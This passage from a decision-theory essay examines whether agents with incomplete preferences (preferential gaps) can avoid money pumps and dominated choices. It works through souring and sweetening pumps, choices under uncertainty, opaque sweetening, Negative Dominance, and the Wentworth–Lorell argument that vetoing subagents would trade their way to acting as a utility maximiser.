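This is compatible with Gustafsson's description of his own pump as forcing, because he uses the word in a different sense. At offer 1, the agent prefers the free egg and could still get it by refusing every offer, so its preferences don't compel it to pay. Only the precaution compels it to pay, and the precaution depends on Decision-Tree Separability and the other principles.

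To be immune to non-forcing pumps, an agent needs a further rule, which Petersen calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, a plan is permissible at a given point if it survives Bradley's method there and no other surviving plan was more choiceworthy at an earlier point. At the second choice in the souring pump, A− and B both survive. But at the first choice, B was acceptable and A− was not, because A was available and better. The rule therefore requires the agent to take B.

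Petersen's rule uses the past only to choose between options that the agent's current preferences leave open. Like the Caprice Rule, it therefore never conflicts with a strict preference, but it violates Decision-Tree Separability. The theorems show what an agent can achieve by following such a rule, and someone who shares Gustafsson's view of sunk costs can accept them all.

Without uncertainty, an agent that follows the rule only reaches results that were acceptable at the start. This is true if the agent looks ahead and reconsiders its plan at every point. It is also true if the agent reasons backwards from the end of the tree, although Bradley's original method isn't enough in that case, because backward induction compares options only locally. And it is true if the agent carries out its original plan, since it chose an acceptable one.

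Petersen extends the results to trees with chance events, under some further assumptions:

- The agent has precise probabilities, and it values a plan by averaging over the ways that chance events might turn out.
- Its preferences between plans don't change as it moves through the tree.
- If it looks ahead and reconsiders, rather than reasoning backwards, the probability of an event must not depend on what it plans to do after the event.

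When a plan involves chance events, its result is a lottery. The theorems guarantee that the agent won't follow a plan if it strictly prefers the lottery from another available plan. They don't determine when an agent with gaps should prefer one lottery to another.

The assumption about probabilities excludes cases like Parfit's hitchhiker. Petersen's theorem for agents that reason backwards covers such cases, but it guarantees only that the agent's earlier and later judgments agree about which plans are permissible. A hitchhiker who judges, both in the desert and in the city, that they won't pay the driver meets this condition and still probably misses the lift. The same is true of a maximiser that chooses afresh in the city, so the loss doesn't come from preferential gaps.

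## Does an agent with gaps do worse when it cannot foresee its choices?

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid dominated strategies if it knows in advance every choice it will face. A commenter on Thornley's post asked whether such an agent would do better to treat the two options in a gap as equally good. The commenter thought this would help when trades come as a surprise and do no harm otherwise. If so, treating gaps as ties weakly dominates keeping them, because it does at least as well in every decision tree and better in some.

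The commenter is right that filling gaps sometimes helps. But every way of filling them also does worse in some trees.

### Thornley's reply

Thornley answered that complete preferences don't protect an agent from surprises either. Suppose an agent can take a Fabergé egg now or move on. It expects that moving on will lead to a choice between the egg minus a dollar and the egg plus a dollar, so it moves on. It then finds that the options are the egg minus one dollar and the egg minus two. It takes the egg minus one dollar, and so ends up a dollar worse off than if it had taken the egg at the start. Thornley attributes the loss to the agent's mistaken belief about its options, not to its preferences.

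His own policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has turned down does not help here, because it would forbid both remaining options.

The reply shows that complete preferences aren't enough to keep an agent out of dominated strategies, but the commenter claimed only that they sometimes help and never hurt. Thornley's tree contains only versions of the egg, and an agent with a gap between eggs and albums ranks those as a maximiser would. Both agents therefore move on and lose a dollar, which is a tie and so consistent with weak dominance.

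### A tree with two soured items

The commenter then gave a tree in which the two agents fare differently. Let A be the egg and B the wedding album, and let A− and B− be the same items minus a dollar. The agent chooses between A− and B− without knowing that another choice will follow.

| First choice | Options at the second choice |
|---|---|
| A− | A or B− |
| B− | B or A− |

The agent has a gap between each version of the egg and each version of the album, so it tosses a fair coin both times. It ends up with A, B−, B or A−, each with probability 1/4, so it gets a soured item half the time. An agent that counts A and B as equal prefers A to B− and B to A−, so it always ends up with A or B. If A and B have a utility of 1 and the soured items have 0.9, the agent with gaps averages 0.95 and the other agent gets 1.

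These utilities treat the egg and the album as equally good, but the agent with the gap does not. It also does worse by its own standards. Suppose it has two utility functions. Both assign 10 to the egg and 1 to each dollar, but one assigns 5 to the album and the other assigns 15. With the album at 5, choosing by coin toss gives the agent an average of (10 + 4 + 5 + 9)/4 = 7, while an even chance of A or B gives it 7.5. With the album at 15, the averages are 12 and 12.5. Under both functions, the agent loses half a dollar on average because it forgoes a dollar half the time.

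The commenter conceded that this doesn't strictly refute incomplete preferences. The agent never chooses an option while strictly preferring another one available at the time.

However, the agent can't treat all its gaps as ties, because A can't be tied with both B and B−. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same point about pizza toppings. The commenter's proposal therefore amounts to adopting a completion, which turns some gaps into ties and others into strict preferences.

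In this tree, a maximiser avoids ending up with A− or B− whichever completion it uses. If it has started with A−, it takes B− at the second choice only if B− has at least as much utility as A. But then B− has more utility than A−, so the maximiser would have started with B−. The same argument, with the egg and the album swapped, rules out ending up with A−. The maximiser needs neither foresight nor memory, because it uses the same ranking for both choices.

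### Why memory doesn't help

In the souring pump, an agent gives up the egg (A) and then has to choose between the album and a soured egg (A−). An agent without foresight can still use its memory here, because it has already turned down A by the time it is offered A− and so knows to refuse A−.

In the commenter's tree, an agent that started with A− has turned down only B−. It doesn't disprefer B− to itself, so its policy allows it to take B− now. B− is a bad result because B was available on the branch that the agent didn't take, and the agent may never find out about that. If it had known the whole tree, it could have used the Caprice Rule to exclude both soured items from the start.

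An agent with gaps would do better if it broke ties by choosing an improvement on what it already has. If it held A−, it would take A over B−, because it strictly prefers A to A− but doesn't strictly prefer B− to A−. This only works if the agent already has something. Suppose the first choice is instead between two closed doors, with A and B− behind one and B and A− behind the other. The agent with gaps again gets a soured item half the time. So does an agent that ranks every egg above every album and picks a door at random, because the only egg behind one of the doors is A−. An agent that counts A and B as equal still always gets A or B.

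Completions also differ in the sweetening pump, where the agent can swap A for B and then B for A+. In the mirror image, the agent starts with B and can swap it for A, then A for B+. The table gives the chance of a dominated result if the agent sees each first choice as a final choice between the items on offer. In the souring pump, for instance, the agent sees only a choice between keeping A and swapping it for B.

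| Tree | Toss a coin across gaps, but remember rejected options | Count A and B as equal, and toss a coin for ties | Rank every egg above every album |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souring pump | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweetening pump | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Mirror-image sweetening pump | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two soured items | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that ranks eggs above albums always keeps A in the sweetening pump, although it could have had A+. The agent with gaps keeps A only half the time. Otherwise it ends up with B or A+, neither of which is a dominated result. If the sweetening pump and its mirror image are equally likely, both agents get a dominated result half the time.

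In these four trees, treating A and B as equal is never worse than keeping the gap, and in one tree it is better. This fits the commenter's claim, but the claim fails once other trees are allowed.

### An unexpected loss

Suppose a completion ranks an egg above an album, and someone offers the agent a simple choice between them. The agent takes the egg. The egg then turns out to be stolen, and the agent has to give it back and pay a large legal bill. Everyone ranks this result below having the album. An agent that tossed a coin because of its gap would have the album half the time. If the album has a utility of 5 and the loss −20, the agent that ranked the egg first gets −20, while the one that tossed a coin averages −7.5.

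The commenter could reply that A and B should be tied, so that both agents toss a coin and do equally well. But an agent that ties A with B must still rank A above B−. If the choice is between A and B−, it always takes A, and half the time the same surprise leaves it worse off than the agent with the gap. Every completion has this problem because A can't tie with both B and B−. At least one of these gaps must become a strict preference, and the preferred option may be the one that goes wrong.

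Either agent can be more likely to suffer this kind of bad luck. If the egg goes wrong with probability $p$ and the album with probability $q$, an agent that always takes the egg suffers the loss with probability $p$, and an agent that tosses a coin suffers it with probability $(p+q)/2$. Always taking the egg is therefore riskier than tossing a coin only if $p > q$.

Thornley argues that if an agent doesn't know what trades are coming, a dominated result can reflect its ignorance and need not reveal a defect in its preferences. One could object that ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because in the tree with two soured items both agents are equally ignorant, yet only the one with gaps loses anything. But the agents are also equally ignorant when they choose between the egg and the album, and there the one with complete preferences does worse. If the difference in results showed that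 preferences with gaps were defective in the first case, it would also show that complete preferences were defective in the second.

The commenter's claim is more defensible as a claim about averages. If an agent's forecast gives the right probability to every tree it might face, including those with stolen eggs, then for any utility function, the policy that maximises expected utility over that forecast does at least as well on average, by that function, as tossing coins across gaps. This is true by definition.

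But the agent has to use the forecast. If it treats every offer as final, it can still do worse on average, even if its utilities are those of the chosen function. For example, if sweetening pumps are much more common than their mirror images, an agent that ranks every egg above every album will repeatedly miss out on the extra dollar.

The guarantee also covers only the chosen function. In the tree with two soured items, a completion that ranks eggs first always gets A, with a utility of 10. Under a second function that values the album at 15, the coin tosses average 12, so an agent that takes that function seriously has no reason to prefer the egg-first completion. Tying A with B and tossing a coin does better by both functions in that tree. The commenter's case is much stronger for the completion that ties them than for completions in general.

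### Options the agent has never considered

An agent may find it hard to forecast its choices correctly, and may not even have thought of some of its future options. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* has a section on cases in which the agent takes a result to be final, then discovers on reaching it that it has another choice to make. Petersen calls this unawareness, and distinguishes it from uncertainty because the agent gives the further choice no probability at all. The theorems on unawareness assume decision trees without chance events.

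If the new choices involve only results that the agent already knew about, nothing goes wrong. The agent was heading for a result that no other known result beat, and that result is still available and still unbeaten after the decision tree grows. The agent also stays as free as before to choose between results that were acceptable at the start.

If new results appear, the agent may discover that a branch it can no longer reach held something better. Petersen remarks that "Complete preferences don't help here", and gives the example of a sweetening pump in which the agent thinks that swapping leads only to the album. An agent that is indifferent between the egg and the album may also keep the egg and regret it later. Petersen is right about the sweetening pump, where the table shows the same risk for both agents. But the remark doesn't hold for the tree with two soured items, where an agent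 with complete preferences avoids the loss without knowing what comes next.

Petersen considers a class of cases in which completeness seems to help. Petersen's solution is to require transitive preferences, since transitivity was what protected the agent with complete preferences. Petersen also extends the rule for choosing between plans, so that the agent never picks a result if it knew earlier that it could have had something better.

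Neither change helps in the commenter's tree. The agent with the egg and the album already has transitive preferences. The extended rule excludes new options on branches the agent has passed, because including them would sometimes leave the agent with no permitted choice, even if its preferences were complete. The album B is on such a branch for an agent that started with A−, so the rule allows that agent to take B−.

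The extended rule does constrain the agent in other trees. For example, if the agent once turned down A, it must choose B over A− despite the gap between them. With enough such constraints, the agent might act as if it had filled all its gaps. Petersen calls this trammelling and proves that it has limits. An agent with transitive preferences may choose freely among options as long as there is a gap between each pair of them and none is worse than something it knew about before.

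A further theorem assumes that comparability is also transitive, so that all results fall into classes and the agent can compare two results if and only if they are in the same class. The agent can then always choose freely among at least as many results as there are classes. If all eggs are in one class and all albums in another, the agent always remains free to choose between the best egg and the best album.

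Many ordinary gaps don't meet this condition. Suppose an agent prefers the egg plus a million dollars to the album. It can then compare that bundle with both the egg and the album, though it can't compare the egg with the album. Thornley said in the replies that a large enough sweetener will often settle a human agent's choice this way, but that a preferential gap doesn't have to work like this.

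Where the theorem applies, an agent can keep its gaps through any number of surprises, but keeping them can still cost it money. In the tree with two soured items, the agent loses a dollar half the time because it is still free to choose either A or B−.

### How much agents can foresee

Later in the same replies, Thornley wrote that he had become less convinced that "knowing trades in advance" was a reasonable assumption for predicting how advanced artificial agents will behave. A commenter had described an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a gap between X and Z. Offered X or Z, it may take Z. It then pays a penny to swap Z for Y and another to swap Y for X, and ends up with X minus two pennies. An agent that foresaw these trades would treat the initial choice as one between X and X minus two pennies, and would take X. Thornley granted that this money pump seems to work on an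 agent without foresight, and that there may therefore be reason to expect advanced agents to have transitive preferences. He added that there are also considerations against expecting this, and mentioned a paper that Adam Bales was writing about them.

Memory would protect this agent only by making it act against its preferences. After turning down X, it would have to keep Z rather than accept Y minus a penny, which it likes less than X but strictly prefers to Z.

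Thornley's concession was about Transitivity, so it doesn't directly apply to the agent with the egg and the album, whose preferences are transitive. But his defence of preferential gaps relies on the same assumption about foresight. Without it, his proof that the agent never has to choose against a strict preference fails, and the agent can lose a dollar in the tree with two soured items.

Another commenter suggested that a superintelligence might forecast so well that it would know much of its decision tree in advance. It could then usually avoid money pumps, and its losses in the remaining ones would be small compared with its gains. This seems plausible for sequences of choices that the agent sets up itself, but less so for trades that depend on what other people decide to offer, since even an excellent forecaster would often have only probabilities for those offers.

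## Does an agent with gaps do worse when outcomes are uncertain?

An agent can know every choice it will face but not how chance events will turn out. Each of its plans then leads to a lottery, and how much worse off a preferential gap makes the agent depends on which lotteries it prefers. On the most common account, the agent can avoid every lottery to which it strictly prefers another available one. But if it only compares options in pairs, it may choose a compromise even though a coin toss between two other options would be better by every standard it has.

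### Sets of utility functions

The agent with the egg and the album has the same two utility functions as before. Both assign $10 to the egg, but one assigns $5 to the album and the other assigns $15. The agent compares two lotteries by their expected utilities under each function. If one lottery has higher expected utility under both functions, the agent strictly prefers it. If each lottery has higher expected utility under one of the functions, the agent has a gap between them.

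Theorists differ on whether an agent can strictly prefer one option to another when the two tie on one of the agent's utility functions. Suppose X scores 5 on both functions, while Y scores 5 on the first and 4 on the second. In the representation by Dubra and colleagues, the agent strictly prefers X, because X is at least as good on every function and better on one. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, counts a strict preference only when every function ranks one option higher, so his agent doesn't strictly prefer X to Y. He accepts this drawback so that someone who maximises any one of the functions never picks an option when the agent strictly prefers another. In Dubra and colleagues' representation, someone who maximises the first function may pick Y even though the agent strictly prefers X.

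If an agent has complete preferences and doesn't prefer Y to X, then X is at least as good as Y for that agent. This doesn't follow if the agent has preferential gaps. Someone who maximises the first of the two functions for the egg and the album takes the egg, which leaves them 5 better off than the album by that function but 5 worse off by the second. The inequality $EU(\pi^*) \geq EU(\pi)$ therefore holds only for the function that the policy maximises. For the agent as a whole, it guarantees only that no other policy is better by every function.

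### Love and money

In an exchange about decision trees with chance events, Thornley describes an agent that cares about love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them. The weight on love can be 0.4 or 0.6, and the remaining weight is on money.

| Option | Love | Money | Score with love at 0.4 | Score with love at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountant with a raise | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
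| Musician | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% accountant with a raise, 90% musician | 9 | 1.1 | 4.26 | 5.84 |

The agent prefers the raise to no raise, but it has a gap between music and either accounting job.

Now suppose the agent can become an accountant at once or try music. If it tries music, there is a 20% chance that someone will offer it the accounting job with the raise, and it would accept half the time. Trying music therefore leads to the lottery in the last row. (Thornley's comment gives the lottery's average money score as 0.11. It should be 1.1, but the conclusion is the same.) Plain accounting is better than the lottery if love has a weight of 0.4 and worse if love has a weight of 0.6, so the agent still has a gap between the two and may become an accountant at once.

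The commenter Thornley was arguing with thinks this passes up a possible gain. If the agent tries music, it ends up with either a job it strictly prefers to plain accounting or one it doesn't disprefer. So trying music can't turn out worse and might turn out better.

### Treating gaps as ties in each state

This argument relies on a looser relation than weak dominance. Thornley calls weak dominance between lotteries "statewise dominance" and thinks advanced agents will plausibly prefer a lottery to any other that it dominates in this way. An agent that chose the dominated lottery would get less of something it cares about in some states and gain nothing in the rest.

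In Thornley's terms, one lottery *pseudodominates* another if in every state the agent either finds its outcome at least as good as the other's or has a gap between the two, and in some state the agent strictly prefers its outcome. A gap therefore counts the same as a tie. Trying music pseudodominates plain accounting but doesn't weakly dominate it, because the agent has a gap between being a musician and being an accountant, so being a musician is not at least as good.

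The commenter argues that agents should avoid any strategy that another one pseudodominates. A strategy and a record of every chance event together determine a final outcome, so he wants to compare strategies by those outcomes alone, one record at a time. He objects that Thornley instead gives the agent a new preference between whole lotteries. If these preferences can be arbitrary, he says, we can't derive anything about what the agent does before it reaches an outcome.

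Thornley replies that they aren't arbitrary, because they depend only on the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The love and money example supports him. If the chance of the raise goes above about 77%, the lottery is better than plain accounting under both weights, and the agent must prefer it.

He also argues that requiring a preference for every pseudodominating lottery would lead to cycles. A is again the egg and B the album, and we toss one fair coin.

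| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Album for certain | B | B |
| First lottery | B− | A+ |
| Egg for certain | A | A |
| Second lottery | A− | B+ |

The album pseudodominates the first lottery, since B is better than B− on heads and there is a gap between B and A+ on tails. In the same way, the first lottery pseudodominates the egg, the egg pseudodominates the second lottery, and the second lottery pseudodominates the album. An agent that followed the requirement would have to prefer each option to the next, in a cycle. If it had all four options and rejected every one that another pseudodominates, it would have nothing left to choose.

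The commenter suspected that Thornley was changing the states from one comparison to the next, but the table uses the same coin throughout. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give a cycle with only three gambles:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble pseudodominates the second, the second pseudodominates the third, and the third pseudodominates the first. If the states are equally likely, all three gambles offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so an agent seems to have no reason to prefer any of them to another.

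These cycles seem to refute the commenter's requirement. They don't refute a weaker principle that permits, but doesn't require, an agent to choose an option that pseudodominates every alternative.

### An extra dollar in one of two boxes

The philosopher Caspar Hare described a case in which comparing outcomes state by state conflicts with comparing the lotteries as wholes. Someone has a gap between a ski holiday and a beach holiday, and adding a dollar to either one wouldn't settle the choice. A fair coin has decided which holiday voucher is in a large box and which is in a regular one. Both boxes are opaque, and the large box also contains a dollar.

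| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Large box | Ski holiday + $1 | Beach holiday + $1 |
| Regular box | Beach holiday | Ski holiday |

The literature calls this case "opaque sweetening". In each state, there is a gap between the contents of the two boxes. But every completion of the person's preferences favours the large box. If $u$ is the utility function of some completion, the difference in expected utility between the large box and the regular one is

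$$\tfrac{1}{2}[u(\text{ski}+\$1)-u(\text{ski})] + \tfrac{1}{2}[u(\text{beach}+\$1)-u(\text{beach})].$$

Both brackets are positive because the person prefers each holiday with a dollar to the same holiday without one. This is true however $u$ ranks the two holidays.

Hare cautiously accepts this reasoning and calls his view prospectism. He argues that the dollar is a reason to take the large box, while any reason to take the regular box is equally a reason to take the large one. Bales and colleagues disagree, as does the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, because the person already knows that, whichever way the coin landed, they don't prefer the large box's contents to the regular box's. Schoenfield thinks a theory goes too far if it forbids an option that the chooser knows is not worse than the other.

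Doody (2019), in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, doesn't find her argument conclusive. When there is a gap between the boxes' contents, neither is at least as good as the other. If each were always at least as good as the other, it would be natural to infer that the regular box is permissible. Doody's own objection to prospectism uses a second case, in which the person can pay a small fee for the large box or roll a die for free. If the die shows one particular number, they get the regular box, and otherwise they get the large one.

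Suppose the fee is ten cents. Paying then gives a holiday and 90 cents, while rolling gives a holiday and a 5/6 chance of a dollar, which is worth about 83 cents on average. If the person values small sums linearly, paying is better on every completion of their preferences. But with probability 5/6, rolling gives the same holiday as paying and ten cents more. Otherwise, it gives the other holiday without the dollar, and the person has a preferential gap between that and what paying gives. Rolling therefore pseudodominates paying (Doody's term is "predominates").

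Doody claims only that rolling is permissible, because it will probably lead to an outcome the person prefers and can't lead to one they disprefer. Prospectism gives no weight to this kind of reason, and he considers that a serious mark against it. He rejects the stronger principle that one must roll, because of the cycles.

But Doody's reason is based on the ten cents the person gains in five cases out of six, and leaves out the 90 cents they give up in the sixth. If the holiday were the same either way, the person would regard giving up the 90 cents as a loss. The money can still matter to them in the sixth case, even though they have no overall preference there.

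Doody is not optimistic about the alternatives either. One alternative is to follow Hare on the two boxes but permit rolling the die. Suppose the large box contains two extra dollars, and one can improve the regular box by adding either a dollar or a lottery ticket with a tiny chance of winning a million. The person prefers the dollar. This mixed view forbids taking the regular box with the dollar, because it can't turn out better than the large box, but permits taking it with the ticket, because the ticket might win. So the view permits taking the regular box only when it contains the addition the person likes less.

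### Is there an argument for taking the dollar?

Francis and Gustafsson defend the large box with the principle of Stochastic Dominance. It requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every outcome, the first is at least as likely to give something at least as good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. It doesn't matter which states produce which outcomes.

They first criticise the idea that an agent may lack a preference now because she would lack it if fully informed. Consider two gambles that each pay a small bonus, one if a coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails. An agent who doesn't know how the coin landed should be indifferent between them, even though she wouldn't be if she knew. So agents can't in general copy the attitudes of their informed selves, and a defender of the regular box would have to explain why they may copy a lack of preference in particular.

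Their positive argument uses the Sure-Thing Principle, under which an agent comparing two gambles can ignore any state in which they give the same outcome. They also assume that if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect, the agent doesn't care which side of a fair coin produces which. For example, the agent doesn't care whether heads gives an apple and tails gives poison or the other way round, and the same is true of an orange and poison.

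Now take three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the next only by a swap between poison and a fruit, so the agent is indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, it is indifferent between the first and the fourth. Both give poison in state 3, so the agent can ignore that state. In the other two states, the apple and the orange have swapped places. The agent therefore doesn't care which side of a coin gives the apple and which gives the orange, even if it has a preferential gap between the two fruits.

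The same reasoning applies to the holidays, provided some third outcome is worse than both in every respect. The regular box is then exactly as good as a box with the two holidays swapped between states. The large box is better than that swapped box by a dollar in both states, so the agent must prefer the large box to the regular one.

Someone could reject the assumption about apples and poison, but Francis and Gustafsson show that one exception to it would lead to others. If the agent cared which side of the coin gave the apple and which gave the orange, then for at least one of those fruits it would also have to care which side gave the fruit and which gave the poison. That is a lot to accept in order to be free to take the regular box.

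The disadvantage of taking the regular box is easier to see when the game is repeated. Suppose the prizes are eggs and albums, and someone plays 1,000 times. Always taking the large box gets them $1,000 more than always taking the regular one. The numbers of eggs and albums will also differ, typically by about 32, but that difference is worth only about $160 by either of the earlier utility functions, so the large boxes are almost certain to be better overall. That isn't true of a single play, but someone who takes the regular box every time because each choice falls in a preferential gap will almost certainly end up worse off by every function.

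Having gaps doesn't by itself permit an agent to leave the dollar. An agent with a set of utility functions and the Caprice Rule takes the large box even in a single play, because that box is better under every function. An agent with gaps may leave the dollar only if it also compares options solely state by state.

### Apples and oranges

An agent that averages over states, however, can prefer a lottery to another option even if it prefers none of the lottery's possible outcomes to that option. Lederman thinks this is implausible enough to justify looking for a different theory.

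He imagines a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no preference between keeping what they have, written (0, 0), and gaining four apples while losing two oranges, written (4, −2). They also have no preference between (0, 0) and (−2, 4). A lottery with an even chance of each trade gives an average gain of one apple and one orange, and the consumer would prefer (1, 1) to (0, 0). Should they therefore prefer the lottery to keeping what they have?

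Under Lederman's Negative Dominance principle, an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another only if it strictly prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The consumer will go home with the result of one trade, not the average of both, and they don't prefer either result to what they already have. The principle therefore implies that they shouldn't prefer the lottery over the two trades to making no trade. For complete preferences, the principle is uncontroversial, because it only rules out preferring a lottery whose best outcome is no better than the other's worst.

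Lederman proves that this principle conflicts with Independence. Suppose the consumer is neutral about risks that involve only one kind of fruit.

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good as (0, 0), and so is the same gamble with oranges. By Independence, so is a lottery with equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
2. Change (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). Both changes add fruit and take nothing away, so by Independence the new lottery is strictly better than (0, 0).
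3. The outcomes (0, 4) and (−4, 4) have the same number of oranges, and an even chance of the two is as good as their average, (−2, 4). Likewise, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2).
4. By Independence, the new lottery is therefore as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2). The consumer must strictly prefer that lottery to (0, 0), and this violates Negative Dominance.

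The same conflict arises under weaker assumptions about risk, so the consumer doesn't have to be exactly risk-neutral. Anyone who values lotteries by a set of expected utilities accepts Independence and has to give up Negative Dominance in cases like this one.

Lederman instead develops a theory that averages the outcomes of a lottery only if the agent can compare all of them with each other. An even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) is as good as (1, 1), but an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4) need not be, although it has the same average. The theory keeps Stochastic Dominance, so it requires taking the large box in Hare's case. Negative Dominance allows this because the large box might contain a ski holiday and a dollar, which the person prefers to the ski holiday without a dollar that might be in the regular box.

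One drawback of the theory is that it violates Independence. Each of the one-fruit gambles in step 1 is as good as (0, 0), but an even chance of playing either is not. Independence also fails in well-known theories of risk aversion, where mixing lotteries can change how bad the worst outcome is. Lederman doubts that this explains the failures in his theory, and says they seem to need "a new justification".

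Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance using an example about pay. A new employee can take a fixed package of $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or an even gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both. Someone who values money and days linearly would presumably prefer the fixed package to the gamble, even if they don't prefer it to either package in the gamble. Francis and Gustafsson say Negative Dominance involves an "overall-ranking fetish", because it requires agents to care about overall rankings of outcomes over and above their reasons for those rankings.

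Their diagnosis seems right for an agent whose gaps come from several things it values separately. Such an agent can say exactly what the fixed package offers more of on average. It is less obvious what to say about an agent that has a gap but can't break its values down into dimensions such as days and dollars.

### Options that are best on no utility function

Even an agent that averages can go wrong if it compares options only in pairs. Evren imagines an academic called Klaus, who has to book a restaurant for a guest without knowing her tastes. One restaurant specialises in vegetarian food and another in meat. A third serves both, but less well. Klaus has one utility function for each taste the guest might have. Scaled up from Evren's example, the scores could be:

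| Booking | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian restaurant | 10 | 0 |
| Meat restaurant | 0 | 10 |
| Restaurant with both | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin between the first two | 5 | 5 |

Klaus doesn't strictly prefer the vegetarian restaurant to the compromise, because the compromise is better on function 2. He doesn't strictly prefer the meat restaurant to it either. So if he compares only the three restaurants, he may book the compromise. But tossing a coin between the other two is better on both functions. If he could have done that, choosing the compromise is a loss by his own standards, whatever view one takes of how to compare gaps in individual states.

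Whether the Caprice Rule permits the compromise depends on which plans one counts. The rule permits it if Klaus's only plans are the three bookings, but not if tossing a coin is also a plan, because the coin toss has higher expected utility than the compromise on both utility functions.

The economist Yuval Heller proposed including this in the definition of rational choice, so that an agent may choose an option only if it would still be acceptable when every mixture of the available options could also be chosen. Evren proves that, in his framework, these are exactly the options that maximise expected utility for at least one utility function in the set. The reasoning resembles the separating-line argument for Wald's theorem, with utility functions in place of states.

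For this to work, the set must include weighted averages of the original functions. Suppose the third restaurant scored 6 on both functions. It would be best on neither, since each specialised restaurant scores 10 on one of them, but no mixture of those two beats it on both. On the equally weighted average, it scores 6 and the others score 5, so Heller's rule permits it. If it scored 4 on both functions, it wouldn't be best on any weighted average, because at least one of the other two always scores 5 or more.

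The rule must also apply to whole plans. In the souring pump, one function makes it best to give up the egg, and the other makes it best to then take the egg minus a dollar, but no function makes both choices best.

A post selected for EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an event about acting with very little idea of the consequences, makes the same argument with sets of probabilities instead of utilities. Suppose the probability of some claim could be anything from below 1% to above 99%. An agent can choose to save 100 lives if the claim is true, save 100 if it is false, or save one for certain. Saving one is never best, but neither of the other options beats it under every probability. A coin toss between the other two saves 50 lives on average, whatever the probability of the claim. The post concludes that it is wrong for an agent to choose an option that is best under none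 of its probability functions, even if the agent can't identify the mixture that beats that option.

One of the competition's judges objected that the preference for the coin toss disappears as soon as the coin has landed. The same is true of Klaus. If the coin selects the vegetarian restaurant, he again has a gap between that restaurant and the compromise. He gains from the toss only if he then goes to the restaurant it selected. Going there never violates a strict preference, but someone who thinks past options are irrelevant will see no reason for him to do so.

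The post describes an even stranger consequence. Suppose four options score (100, 0), (0, 100), (3, 3) and (4, 4) on the agent's two functions. A lottery with a 90% chance of the third option and a 5% chance of each of the first two averages 7.7 on both functions, so the agent must prefer it to the fourth option. Yet the agent doesn't prefer any result of the lottery to the fourth option, and 90% of the time it gets something strictly worse. Agents with complete preferences also accept a high chance of a small loss for a low chance of a large gain, but they strictly prefer the large gain to the option they gave up.

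This is probably the best case for Negative Dominance, which forbids such a preference. But Klaus can sometimes do better without a lottery. If he has to book for two guests, and his functions add up over the two bookings, he can choose the vegetarian restaurant once and the meat restaurant once. This plan scores 10 on both functions, while choosing the compromise twice scores 8 on both. Negative Dominance allows him to prefer this plan because it involves no chance. The Caprice Rule requires him to reject the two compromises if he considers both bookings together.

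## Does a weak advantage give an agent reason to fill its gaps?

An agent with preferential gaps can gain by filling them in advance if it would otherwise sometimes end up with a dominated result. If it already follows the Caprice Rule in a known decision tree, filling the gaps neither helps nor harms it. Writers on AI safety care about this because some of them want to build artificial agents that keep their gaps.

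### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth once held that an agent with gaps could avoid exploitation by acting like a committee, in which every member has a utility function and can veto any trade. Nate Soares persuaded him that such a committee would do better by making a deal. Wentworth and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, with themselves as the committee. They have to share a pizza, and their utilities are:

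| Topping | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could agree to drop one veto each.

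Whether both gain from this depends on the offers they expect. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, there is a 20% chance that someone offers them anchovy, and if they have anchovy, there is a 60% chance that someone offers them pepperoni. No further offers follow.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Wentworth's expected utility | Lorell's expected utility |
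|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both vetoes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Drop both vetoes | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Wentworth drops his veto, Lorell drops his with probability 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

If they drop both vetoes outright, the chance of anchovy falls too far for Lorell. Drawing lots fixes this. In the last row, the chance of anchovy is the same as before the deal, and a tenth of the probability has moved from mushroom to pepperoni, so both gain.

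Wentworth and Lorell claim that a deal like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and some third option. If there is no such trio, the agent's gaps work like ties. Its options then fall into ranked classes, and numbering the classes in order gives a utility function. They conclude that an agent that has made every worthwhile deal acts as a utility maximiser.

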